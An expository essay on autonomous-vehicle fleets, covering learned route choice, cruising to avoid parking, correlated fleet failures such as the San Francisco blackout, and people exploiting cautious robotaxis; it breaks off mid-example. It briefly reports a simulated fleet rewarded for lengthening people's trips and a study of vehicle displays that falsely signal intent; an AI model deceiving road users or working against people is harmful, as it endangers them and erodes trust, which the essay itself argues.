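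The experiment shows that standard learning algorithms can fail on a very easy problem. It is weaker evidence of what fleets will do, since an operator could start with an ordinary route planner and change its choices cautiously. A two-route network also makes it easy for the whole population to shift from one equilibrium to the other.

In *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics*, Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025) compared fleets with different aims on a larger network. They simulated 1,200 drivers in Csömör, a small town in Hungary, with two origins, two destinations and three routes between each pair. After 1,000 days they replaced 377 of the drivers (31 percent) with automated cars that each learned separately. The remaining people kept their old habits for the next 3,000 days and then adapted for another 2,000. The table compares the end of the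 simulation with the days just before the automated cars arrived. A minus sign means shorter trips.

| What the reward favoured | Automated cars' travel time | People's travel time | All travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short trips for the car itself (selfish) | −4.6% | +0.7% | −1.0% |
| Short trips for itself and everyone (social) | −4.2% | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| Short trips for everyone (altruistic) | +23.1% | −0.3% | +7.1% |
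| Long trips for people (malicious) | +36.3% | +5.4% | +15.1% |

The selfish cars crowded onto the best routes, and some human drivers moved to worse ones. The average loss to human drivers was small and was measured over only three runs of each simulation, so it could be partly chance. It also varied across the town, and some groups of drivers gained.

The selfish cars did better than people in this simulation, which can't happen in the two-road model. The simulated people chose partly at random and relied on their own past trips, while each automated car could see which routes recent drivers had taken. Some of the fleet's advantage may therefore have come from better information and more consistent choices, rather than from pushing people onto slower routes.

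The altruistic fleet made traffic slower even though its reward was the average travel time of everyone on the road at about the same time, so a fleet's stated aim is not a reliable guide to its effect. One likely reason is that a single car hardly changes that average, which made it hard for each car to learn whether its own choice had helped. Lazar and colleagues avoided this problem by having one controller choose for every automated car. The malicious fleet lengthened people's trips, but it lengthened its own by almost seven times as much in percentage terms.

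### Empty cars that cruise instead of parking

After dropping off its owner in a city centre, an automated car can park, go home or drive around until the owner needs it again. It doesn't need to travel quickly while empty. *The autonomous vehicle parking problem* (Millard-Ball, 2019) compares the costs of these options for 86,453 car trips to downtown San Francisco. Drivers who paid for parking there spent an average of $2.94 an hour, while an electric car moving at 2 km/h would cost $0.48 an hour to run.

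An empty car costs less per hour to run the slower it goes, so it saves money by driving into traffic jams. Millard-Ball simulated this with cars that usually turned onto the slowest street at each junction. Without communicating, they gathered on the same few streets and slowed each other down. With 4,000 cars, equal to less than 15 percent of peak parking demand, their speed fell below 2 km/h. A jam like this would need no software fault, since the cars would be working as intended.

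If every trip used the cheapest option, 40 percent of cars would cruise, 13 percent would find free street parking further away and 8 percent would go home. The rest already had free parking. The average cost of parking would fall from $4.66 a trip to $0.48. Millard-Ball calculates, using a standard estimate of how drivers respond to parking prices, that the number of trips would rise by 98 percent. Detours and cruising would add another 8 percent, so driving would increase by 106 percent in total.

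Most of that increase comes from cheaper parking and very little from cruising. If cars cruised at normal downtown speeds, cruising would cost $1.98 an hour and only 6 percent of cars would do it, but total driving would still rise by 112 percent because cars would travel further to reach free spaces. Other assumptions about how drivers respond to prices give increases of 62 to 152 percent. Millard-Ball presents the calculation as an illustration of scale, not a forecast. It keeps parking prices fixed and ignores the possibility that the streets lack room for twice as many trips. It also assumes that most cars serve a single owner, whereas a shared taxi can pick up someone else.

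*Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) analysed Waymo's reports to the California regulator on its driverless taxis from August 2023 to December 2025, which cover 86 million miles and almost 14 million trips. The taxis had a passenger on board for about 54 percent of those miles. This share was 36 percent in the first month and levelled off at 55 to 57 percent from mid-2025. The other miles included driving to a pickup, waiting, and moving to another area. Estimates for ordinary ride-hailing also put driving without a passenger above 40 percent, so Waymo's empty share is not clearly worse.

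These figures can't show whether cars are cruising to avoid parking, because slow cruising adds very few miles. Near the end of 2025, Waymo cars waited an average of about 18 minutes between trips. A car that crawled at 2 km/h for that long would add only 600 metres to its mileage but occupy the street for the full 18 minutes. To detect this, a city would need to know how long empty cars spend moving on each street.

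A charge per mile would reward slow driving, and cheap parking at the edge of the centre would make driving into the city even cheaper. Millard-Ball therefore proposes charging for time spent on public streets, whether the car is parked or moving, along with a separate charge for distance or energy. If parking costs $4 an hour and cruising costs $0.48, a charge of $3.52 for each hour of cruising would remove the financial incentive to cruise instead of parking.

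## When many vehicles running the same software fail together

The cruising cars in Millard-Ball's simulation jammed the streets because they all made the same choice for the same reason. Cars running the same software can also make the same mistake together. When human drivers reach a dead traffic light, some stop, some drive through and others follow them. A thousand cars running one program are more likely to respond the same way, and if that response is to stop and wait, hundreds of them can be stopped at the same time.

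### The same average, a different worst case

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars, and each has a 1 percent chance of stalling on any given evening. If the stalls are independent, an average of 10 cars stall each evening, and more than 20 stall on only about one evening in 670. If a single cause stalls either every car or none, the average is still 10, but all 1,000 cars stall together on one evening in 100.

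In real fleets, some stalls are probably independent and others share a cause. If a tenth of the risk comes from a shared cause, about nine cars stall on a normal evening, and all 1,000 stall about once every three years. Such a fleet has almost an even chance of going two years without a mass failure. Until the first mass failure, its records look like those of a fleet with only independent stalls.

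A mass failure also does more damage per car, because the stalled cars wait for the same recovery crews. If the crews clear 20 cars an hour, 10 stalled cars wait about 15 minutes on average, while 1,000 wait about 25 hours.

| Cause of the stalls | Cars stalled on a typical evening | Evenings when all 1,000 stall | Average waiting time per evening (car-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10 | practically none | 3 |
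| One-tenth shared | 9 | 1 in 1,000 | 27 |
| Entirely shared | 0 | 1 in 100 | 250 |

For *N* cars that each stall with probability *p*, the standard deviation of the number stalled is

√(*Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)ρ])

where ρ (rho) is the correlation between any two cars. In the example it is 3.1 cars when ρ is 0 and 99.5 when ρ is 1. Even a correlation of 0.01, which nobody would notice by watching two cars, raises it to 10.4. Adding cars makes independent stalls more predictable as a share of the fleet, but it doesn't dilute a shared cause. This matters more as fleets grow. Waymo had more than 2,500 cars in December 2025, according to Republic World (2025), and 4,488 by the following November, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

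### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) reported to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars were in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. This caused little trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level, answers slowed, and some cars were left waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

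The filing lists 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. Many of the 829 cars must have stopped more than once, so some accounts were wrong to report more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. In over 96 percent of cases the car drove on by itself, and Waymo points out that ordinary congestion caused some of the stops.

The consequences were still serious. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the one at the substation. The Voice of San Francisco reports that city staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold.

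The cars could usually handle the junctions. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. The weak point was the remote assistants they all relied on. According to The Voice of San Francisco, there were about 70 of them, across Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines.

A queue for help can grow suddenly. Suppose 70 assistants serve 800 cars, and each request takes two minutes. If a car needs help once in every 30 minutes of driving, about 50 cars are stopped at any moment and some assistants are free. If dark traffic signals triple this rate to once in every 10 minutes, the queue grows, because the assistants can release only 35 cars a minute. It stops growing when only 350 cars are still driving, since together they make 35 requests a minute. That leaves 450 cars stopped, nine times as many as before, with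 each stop lasting about 13 minutes.

Stopped cars can also trap each other. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, observes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the assistants might have needed to free them in a particular order. That is hard when the system handles each car's request separately.

It isn't clear how much the cars added to the gridlock. Human drivers jammed the streets too, and police had to direct traffic at some junctions. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

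### The mass stop in Wuhan

A larger simultaneous failure happened in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026, when robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service began stopping in the road at 8:57 p.m. According to AP, police said that more than 100 cars had stopped because of a "system malfunction" and that no one was hurt. Caixin Global (2026) reports minor collisions and puts the service's fleet in the city at over 1,000 cars. If 1,000 cars each had an independent 1 percent chance of stalling, 100 would almost never stall at once.

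凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) attributes the failure to a lost connection with Baidu's central servers, which triggered a rule that makes a car stop where it is. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that Baidu had not published the cause by September, by which time the service had quietly returned to some outer districts.

When a self-driving car's software can't handle a situation, stopping is usually sensible for a single car on a quiet street. Stopping on an elevated expressway is dangerous even for one car, and when 100 cars stop there together, they also block anyone coming to help.

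### Queues, standoffs and closed lanes

Cars can get in each other's way without any citywide emergency. *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos* (Herger, 2026) describes a video of 23 Waymo cars lined up behind a van in San Francisco, apparently because none of them would cross a double solid line to pass it. Among human drivers, someone would probably have crossed the line illegally, and others would have followed. A single video is weak evidence, but it illustrates how a rule that delays one car by a few minutes can block a street when every car in the queue obeys it.

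*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) mentions another video, in which three Waymo cars block a residential street. Two appear to have hit each other, and the third seems to have stopped when it detected them. Identical cars can also get stuck by mirroring each other's moves, though cars with different software can deadlock too, as the standoffs in Austin showed.

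The freeway incidents of November 2026 were a different kind of shared failure, in which cars repeated a mistake. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, on Interstate 280, another tried to pass Highway Patrol cars holding back traffic while officers cleared debris, as Potter recounts in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and the company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, according to Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Waymo says no one was hurt and nothing was hit.

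If one copy of a program drives past the cones, the next copy may well do the same, whereas one person doing so is only weak evidence about what the next driver will do. This is why a handful of incidents led to a recall of the whole fleet. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, reports that the recall followed 11 entries into closed lanes. A second recall, announced the same day, concerned cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

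Shared software should also make repairs quicker, because one correction can reach every car, but the correction has to work. Similar incidents in May had already led to a nationwide pause and changes by Waymo, but the regulator said that cars kept entering construction zones afterwards.

### How a fleet can be safer and still block streets

The same cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. In Waymo's analysis of 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver up to June 2026, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in comparable places. That is 82 percent fewer, or about 841 crashes avoided. Crashes with serious injuries were 95 percent fewer.

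The human figure is adjusted upward for crashes that people don't report to the police. Without the adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be 74 percent lower. An independent study summarised in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo against 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT quoted by Sataua, cautions that Waymo's software keeps changing, so the cars on the road today may differ from those that drove many of the recorded miles.

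Cars that rarely crash can still block streets. A car that stops whenever it is unsure avoids many crashes but holds up the people behind it. The crash rate doesn't include such delays, even when an ambulance is held up for 40 minutes. Waymo's comparison counts only crashes in which something touched the Waymo car, so it also leaves out a collision between two other vehicles swerving around a stopped robotaxi. The human benchmark excludes freeways, so the 82 percent figure is little help in judging the November incidents.

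Mileage is also a poor guide to rare shared failures. Waymo's margins of error treat crashes as independent, which is reasonable for ordinary collisions. But hundreds of millions of miles include many left turns, very few citywide power cuts and perhaps no major earthquake. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should respond to the blackout by demanding proof that the cars can handle an earthquake.

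So far the safety benefit looks much larger than the harm from blockages, since no harm reported from San Francisco comes close to that of 841 injury crashes. This could change as fleets grow, because a mass stop during an earthquake or large fire could do far more damage than one during a power cut.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to hire more remote assistants. In the example with 800 cars, the company would need at least 134 to prevent the long queue, and more than half would have nothing to do on a normal day. A company could instead train staff from other departments to help in an emergency. Neither solution works if the cars lose their connection, as may have happened in Wuhan.

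Waymo chose to reduce the number of requests. It can now mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there request confirmation at dark signals less often, and a sudden rise in requests alerts its staff. This directly addresses what went wrong in December, but it also removes a human check from many cars at once. If one unchecked crossing in 1,000 went wrong, 7,000 crossings in a day would include seven bad ones.

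Cars could also be designed to handle more on their own when remote help doesn't come. A draft Chinese national standard described by 凤凰网科技 would require a car's own systems to respond sensibly when its connection is unstable or remote help fails. Smith wants the industry's technical definitions to set a minimum for a safe fallback, since a car that simply pauses in a live lane does something a human driver would not. Pulling over is usually better, but a car that already can't interpret its situation may have to cross several lanes of traffic to do it.

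Another approach is to make the cars less alike. Suppose the 1,000-car fleet runs four versions of the software, each on 250 cars and each with an independent 1 percent chance of stalling all its cars on a given evening. Some cars now stall on about 4 percent of evenings, but the whole fleet stalls on only one evening in 100 million, and average waiting time falls from 250 car-hours an evening to about 65. However, each version needs its own testing and builds up a safety record a quarter as fast. If one version is safest, running the others means more crashes. The versions may also share flaws, especially if the same engineers trained them on the same data, and a power cut would affect them all.

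Randomness has fewer drawbacks in a standoff. Suppose two cars are face to face, and each repeatedly decides whether to go or wait. If one car chooses at random with equal odds, it has a 50 percent chance each round of doing the opposite of the other, whatever the other does, so the chance of breaking the deadlock within five rounds is about 97 percent. This works even if the cars come from rival companies that have no agreement, but only at walking pace, because sometimes both cars will start to move.

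Rival companies could avoid the guesswork by agreeing on a rule for which car gives way. For example, the car whose heading is closer to north could go first unless the other has no room to reverse. Every company would have to adopt the rule, though, and human drivers wouldn't know it. A rule that robotaxis always yield to people would be easier to learn, but drivers who knew it could cut the robotaxis off on purpose.

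## Why people take advantage of predictably careful machines

Pedestrians as well as drivers could take advantage of a robotaxi that always yields. Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, models the meeting of a pedestrian and an automated car as a game of chicken. In a simple version of this crossing game, a pedestrian at the kerb gains 1 by crossing ahead of an approaching car, loses *L* if the car hits them, and gets 0 by waiting. If the car yields with probability *p*, stepping out is worth

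*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

on average, which is above zero only if

*p* > *L*/(1 + *L*)

If *L* is 99, the pedestrian should step out only when the chance that the car yields is above 99 percent. Most human drivers stop for someone in the road, but a few are drunk, distracted or reckless, and a 1 percent chance of meeting one is enough to keep the pedestrian waiting. A real collision is much worse than 99 short waits, so in practice an even smaller chance is enough. Careful drivers get through town faster because pedestrians know that some drivers are careless.

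If pedestrians know that a car will always yield, this deterrent disappears, and stepping out is worth 1 no matter how bad a collision would be. *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* reaches the same result for cyclists.

This 2018 analysis calculates an equilibrium in which cyclists wait 94% of the time, even though human drivers stop about 97% of the time. For an automated car, stopping is the best choice whatever the cyclist does, so the cyclist always goes. Collisions happen in about one in 590 encounters with human drivers and in none with automated cars. Cyclists therefore gain time and safety, while the car's passengers lose time.

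Some of this behavior would be people using rights they already have. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016), a summary of the same research, observes that on most streets pedestrians now give way to cars even when the law gives them priority. "Exploitation" is a fair word for stepping out mid-block to force a car to brake, but not for using a marked crossing.

Even a careful car needs room to stop. If it reacts within half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it stops in about 9 metres from 30 km/h and 21 metres from 50 km/h. Stepping out closer than that is dangerous however good the software is, so the deterrent to pedestrians weakens most on slow city streets.

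### What happens as the automated share grows

The effect on traffic depends on whether pedestrians can tell which cars are automated. Suppose they can't. If a fraction *a* of cars always yield and human drivers yield with probability *h*, the chance that the next car yields is

*p* = *a* + (1 − *a*)*h*

If *L* is 99 and human drivers yield nine times in ten, pedestrians keep waiting until more than 90 percent of cars are automated. If a collision is a million times as bad as a wait and human drivers fail to yield only once in 1,000, pedestrians keep waiting until the automated share reaches 99.9 percent. Looking like any other car therefore protects automated cars until nearly all the human drivers have gone. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* reports the qualification in Millard-Ball's paper that people may wait to be sure a car has seen them while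 the two kinds of car are mixed and hard to tell apart.

The few remaining human drivers would then become a hazard. In the example, nobody steps out below the 90 percent threshold, but just past it everyone does, and one crossing in 100 ends in a collision with a human driver. Real pedestrians differ in how much risk they accept, so the change would be more gradual.

Robotaxis with sensors on the roof are easy to recognise, so pedestrians can take advantage of the first ones to arrive. If a car passes every six seconds and 10 percent of cars are automated, a pedestrian waits about a minute on average for an automated one. At 50 percent, the wait is about 12 seconds. The human drivers behind the automated car have to stop too, so even a small automated share gives pedestrians regular chances to cross.

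On a busy street where every car yields to pedestrians, the cars may hardly move. If people arrive at a crossing at random, *q* per second on average, and each takes five seconds to cross, the crossing is clear for a fraction e<sup>−5*q*</sup> of the time. That is 61 percent with one person every ten seconds but 8 percent with one every two seconds, and cars can use even less because they need time to pull away. Robotics researchers call this the freezing robot problem. In UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*, Millard-Ball compares the passenger's experience to driving down a street full of unaccompanied five-year-olds.

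He expects the delays to push some trips in dense centres towards walking and cycling, and to discourage people from adopting automated cars. This would limit the problem, because fewer people would use the cars in centres where they are slow.

### Experiments on cooperation with machines

Danger is the only deterrent in the crossing game, but in real life guilt and courtesy also hold people back. Suppose guilt about pushing in front of someone reduces the pedestrian's payoff by *g*. Stepping out in front of a car that always yields is then worth 1 − *g*, and guilt is the only deterrent left, so it matters a great deal how people feel about taking advantage of a machine.

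*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine online experiments that tested this. Almost 2,000 participants played games for small sums of money, and the researchers told each one whether the other player was a person or an AI agent. In the first experiments, they said the AI was being developed to reason much as people do, and it cooperated about as often as human players had.

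The clearest result came from the trust game. The first player can end the game, leaving both players with 30 points each, or let the second player decide. The second player can then give both players 70 points each, or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. Every 100 points was worth $2.

The prisoner's dilemma uses the same payoffs, but the players choose at the same time. Each player gets 70 if both cooperate and 30 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 100 and the cooperator gets nothing. In chicken, a player who cooperates with a defector still gets 20, and both get nothing if both defect. In the stag hunt, each player gets 100 if both cooperate, and a player who defects always gets 50.

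| Game and role | Participants in the experiment | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 403 (both roles) | 74% | 78% |
| Trust, second player | 403 (both roles) | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 201 | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 204 | 69% | 56% |
| Stag hunt | 205 | 86% | 80% |
| Reciprocity, final choice | 326 (all roles) | 43% | 22% |

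Mistrust doesn't explain the gap. In the trust game, 79 percent of second players had expected a person to cooperate, and 83 percent had expected the AI to. In chicken, the figures were 67 and 70 percent. People also handed the decision to an AI as readily as to a person when they stood to gain from its cooperation.

The stag hunt tested whether people simply want to beat machines. In that game, a player who defects against a cooperator scores more than the cooperator but 50 points less than they would have by cooperating. People cooperated with the AI only slightly less than with other people, and the difference was small enough to be chance. People seem to want the extra money, and they have fewer scruples about taking it from a machine.

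Karpus and colleagues designed the reciprocity game to make the other player's kindness unmistakable. The first player passes the decision to the second, who can either stop and keep a safe payoff or pass the decision back with nothing extra to gain. The first player then either splits the money equally or takes all of it. Only 22 percent of first players split the money with an AI, compared with 43 percent with a person. Those who took everything felt less guilty if the other player was an AI.

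The evidence is strong for the trust game but weaker for chicken, the game most like a road encounter. The gaps in chicken and the prisoner's dilemma are significant at the usual 5 percent level only because the researchers used one-sided tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction. Both gaps would just miss that level in two-sided tests. In four follow-up experiments with 636 participants, the researchers described the AI differently. People still took advantage of it in the trust game, but they cooperated more than before in chicken. Karpus and colleagues attribute this partly to greater caution during the COVID-19 pandemic.

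Half the participants in those follow-ups learned that the AI was earning money for an institution, and they still exploited it in the trust game. But depriving an institution of money is different from delaying a passenger who is late for work. The games were also anonymous and each participant played only once, so the results provide little evidence of how people behave after months of sharing streets with the same robotaxis.

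### Japan and the United States

*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compares how 600 people in Japan and the 604 Americans from the original experiments played the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma. Among second players in the trust game, 66 percent of Japanese participants cooperated with a person and 56 percent with an AI, compared with 75 and 34 percent of Americans. In the prisoner's dilemma, Japanese participants cooperated at almost the same rate with people (41 percent) as with the AI (42 percent).

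The researchers had predicted that people in Japan would exploit the AI too, though possibly less. They conclude that the effect is absent there, which goes slightly beyond the data. The ten-point gap in the trust game could be chance or a real effect that is hard to detect with groups of this size. The evidence that the effect is smaller in Japan is much stronger, at least in the trust game.

Guilt may be part of the reason. On a scale from 0 to 6, people who had taken advantage of a cooperative AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average in Japan and 0.7 in the United States. They gave these ratings after seeing the result, so the ratings don't establish that guilt, or the expectation of it, influenced the choice. But they are consistent with the idea that how people treat machines depends on local attitudes. If it does, self-driving cars tuned on American streets may drive more defensively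 than necessary in Tokyo.

### What people do on real streets

There is less evidence from outside the laboratory. Exploitation would explain why people cut in more tightly ahead of Waymo cars, but the gap also depends on traffic density and how much room the car leaves. The field experiments that Chung and colleagues cite suggest that drivers behave differently when they can recognise an automated car.

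In a 2023 interview with Amsterdam Drone Week, *Can man and machine work together?*, Karpus said that people in his group's virtual-reality experiments slowed down less often for an empty automated car than for a car with a human driver. He gave no figures. People may be more considerate when the automated car has a passenger.

Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, used a real vehicle that sometimes did not yield. Twenty-seven people each crossed its path 20 times. The vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, so the pedestrians had to take small steps to match its speed. A person on board could stop the vehicle at once by releasing a switch.

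The vehicle followed a model called sequential chicken, which divides each path into boxes. Every half-second, the vehicle chose between full speed and half speed. The model works backwards from the point where the paths meet, using the equilibrium value of each choice to work out the choice before it. In equilibrium, each side becomes more likely to slow down as the two get closer, but there is always some chance that neither will.

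Pedestrians went first in 57 percent of the contested situations. That figure is a poor guide to who would go first on a street, because the experimenters started the vehicle closer after a pedestrian won and further back after a pedestrian lost, which pushes the results towards an even split. The experiment also had no vehicle that always yielded, so it can't show how much the refusals to yield changed people's behaviour.

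The most direct evidence of exploitation came from three emergency stops, a small number in 540 crossings. All three pedestrians said afterwards that they had deliberately tested the person holding the switch, and would have been less aggressive without that protection. They had worked out that this person was certain to protect them, and relied on it.

Reports about robotaxis in service are mostly anecdotes. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) quotes Chris Ludwick, a product manager at Waymo, as saying that the company has been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive" because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. One pedestrian described a Waymo accelerating as soon as he had walked past its front. NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025) mentions abrupt lane changes and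 illegal U-turns. Ludwick's account is good evidence that Waymo found excessive caution caused problems in San Francisco, but it doesn't establish that people were taking advantage of the cars' caution.

It is also unclear whether making Waymo's cars more assertive has made them less safe. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a CNN investigation that found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. But nobody can say whether assertiveness caused them without a count of similar close calls involving human drivers, or Waymo cars before the change. Waymo's overall crash figures don't answer the question either, because they combine miles driven before and after the change.

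Yielding can also injure people if the car brakes hard. Richman (2026), in *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*, reports that sudden braking and unpredictable manoeuvres have hurt test drivers in Waymo and Zoox cars, and that some needed months off work. If some of that braking was for people who stepped out or cut in, then taking advantage of careful cars can hurt the people inside them, but we can't tell from the injuries alone why the cars braked.

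A better test would be to run cars with the same software along the same streets, some with visible markings and sensors and some without, and count how often people step out or cut in front of them. Repeating the test for several months would show whether people learn to take advantage of the cars' caution.

### The trading robot in Oslo

People can exploit predictable software even if it wasn't designed to be kind. *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012), a judgment of Norway's Supreme Court (Norges Høyesterett), describes how two day traders profited from a program run by the broker Timber Hill. The program offered to buy and sell thinly traded shares on the Oslo stock exchange, and earned the difference between its two prices. After every purchase from it, the program raised both prices, by as much for a small purchase as for a large one.

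The two men did not know each other, but both spotted the flaw. Each bought a large block of shares from the program, made several small purchases to push its prices up, then sold everything back at the higher price. Suppose the program buys at 100 kroner, sells at 101 and moves both prices up by half a krone after each purchase. A trader buys 1,000 shares at 101 and then makes four purchases of ten shares each. The program's buying price is now 102.5, so the trader sells the 1,000 shares back for a profit of 1,500 kroner and loses about 10 kroner on the other 40 shares. The trick also worked in reverse, starting with a sale.

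Between November 2007 and March 2008, one trader made 243,000 kroner this way and the other 156,442, before fees. A district court gave them suspended prison sentences in 2010, but an appeal court acquitted them in 2011. The Supreme Court upheld the acquittals in May 2012 by three votes to two.

All five judges agreed that the trades fitted the wording of the ban on market manipulation. The majority acquitted the traders, with some doubt, because Norwegian law allows this when conduct fits a ban's wording but lawmakers did not mean to punish it. The traders had acted openly, with real money at risk, and had done little harm to the wider market. Expert witnesses said that other traders accepted the practice, and Timber Hill had since corrected the program. The majority also reasoned that a company may sensibly choose a cheap program and accept that some people will profit from its weaknesses.

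The dissenting judges saw an important difference between exploiting a program and outwitting a poor trader. A person who keeps losing money in the same way soon notices and stops, but a program repeats the mistake until someone responsible for it finds out. In this case that took months, and every round of trades put false prices on the market.

The ruling did not give people general permission to manipulate a market when the other party is a robot. Knudsen (2012), the prosecutor in the case, says in his presentation *Robotsaken* that it depends on the facts, since the majority had doubts and new European rules were on the way. Fixing the problem also carries different risks in this case than on the road. Timber Hill could make its program less exploitable without endangering anyone, but a car company that changes how its cars yield changes the odds that a car hits someone.

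### Refusing to yield

An automated car can restore the deterrent by sometimes refusing to yield. In the crossing game, a refusal rate above 1/(1 + *L*) is enough. With *L* at 99, a car that refused one time in 50 would deter every pedestrian who knew the odds. But a small child or someone looking at a phone may step out anyway, and the car would hit one in 50 of them. Regulators should not allow this policy for cars travelling at normal speed.

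Soni and Fox suggest replacing the threat of a collision with something milder and more frequent, such as passing uncomfortably close. The milder the penalty, the more often the vehicle has to impose it. Pedestrians in their study behaved as if the penalty for a conflict were equivalent to losing only three seconds. At that value, someone who would save one second by going first waits only if the vehicle refuses to yield more than one time in four. Their approach is reasonable for a delivery robot at walking pace, where contact would rarely do serious harm, although people who are frail or can't see well would bear more of the risk.

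The three emergency stops reveal another weakness. A threat not to yield works only if people believe that nothing will prevent the vehicle from carrying it out. A car that brakes whenever a collision is close has the same kind of protection as the experimental vehicle, so once people know about it, they can treat the car's refusal to yield as a bluff.

Waymo's assertiveness, as Ludwick describes it, is a more modest change. A car that sets off promptly when its path is clear gives people fewer openings to push in, and it doesn't have to threaten anyone already in the road. But it leaves a smaller margin for error if someone who has just cleared its path stumbles or turns back.

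### Signals that overstate resolve

A car could also bluff with a display on its outside, known as an external human–machine interface (eHMI). *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?* (Liu, Sun and Tian, 2025) models a junction where an automated car is going straight and a human driver wants to turn left across its path. The display can announce, truthfully or falsely, that the car will go first or that it will yield. For example, the car might announce that it is going first and then yield, so that the human driver slows down and both are safer.

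Liu and colleagues based the drivers' preferences on recordings of real junctions and examined 484 combinations of conditions. A successful lie improved safety in 40 of them, or 8.3 percent. In 28 of these, the aim was for the human driver to yield, and in the other 12 it was for the human driver to go first. A driving experiment in virtual reality supported the result, but when participants had little trust in the display, using it made the encounters less efficient.

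That finding about trust is a strong argument against lying, because lies that help in a few encounters can make people doubt the display in all of them. In the crossing game, a message that the car won't stop deters people only if it is true more than 1% of the time. If the car always stops, people who meet it often will learn to ignore the message, even when wet brakes keep the car from stopping. Displays are more useful for true information that people can't easily see, such as whether the car has detected them.

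### Penalties and separation

Fines can deter people without putting them in danger. If time is worth $20 an hour, a ten-second wait costs a pedestrian less than 6 cents, so a $50 fine for one crossing in 900 would cancel the gain from not waiting. Automated cars carry cameras that could record the evidence, and a number plate is enough to identify a driver who cuts in dangerously. Identifying pedestrians would probably require face recognition on every street that robotaxis use, which is a lot of surveillance just to keep traffic moving. Pedestrians who have the right of way also can't be fined for crossing.

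This approach is honest, because people know the rule and the car can still stop for everyone. But it relies on people knowing that a fine is likely. The arithmetic above also assumes that they respond to small risks of a fine as the crossing game predicts.

The remaining option is to keep people and automated cars apart. Millard-Ball describes two ways for a city to do this. The city can remove crossings, put up fences and enforce the rules against jaywalking, or it can turn central streets over to pedestrians and have cars drop passengers at the edge. Fences keep traffic fast but delay people on foot. A 200-metre detour saves each car a few seconds and takes a pedestrian almost two and a half minutes at a normal walking pace. Pedestrian streets inconvenience passengers instead, and the city would need exceptions for people who can't walk far.

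Karpus also favours keeping machines and people apart where people would be tempted to take advantage of the machines, and argued for this at a conference on drones. Drones can have their own airspace, but robotaxis have to pick people up where they are. Separation can protect self-driving cars on motorways and main roads, but on ordinary city streets the cars will still encounter people who know they will stop.

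## Deciding how to act when the counterpart may be a person or a machine

An automated car meets drivers who push in, drivers who give way and other automated cars, and it often has to act before it can tell them apart. Game theorists use the word "type" for any hidden feature of a counterpart that affects its behaviour, such as being automated, human, in a hurry or inattentive. An agent that doesn't know the type can give each possibility a probability, revise the probabilities as it watches, and choose the action with the best average result. *Improving Automated Driving through POMDP Planning with Human Internal States* (2020) treats driving this way because sensors can measure a car's position and speed but not its driver's intentions or aggressiveness.

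### An example with two types

Suppose an automated car meets another car where the road narrows. On this road 30 percent of cars are automated and always yield, while people yield half the time. Going first gains 1 if the other car yields and loses 5 if it doesn't, and waiting is worth 0. If the other car yields with probability *p*, going is worth

*p* − 5(1 − *p*) = 6*p* − 5

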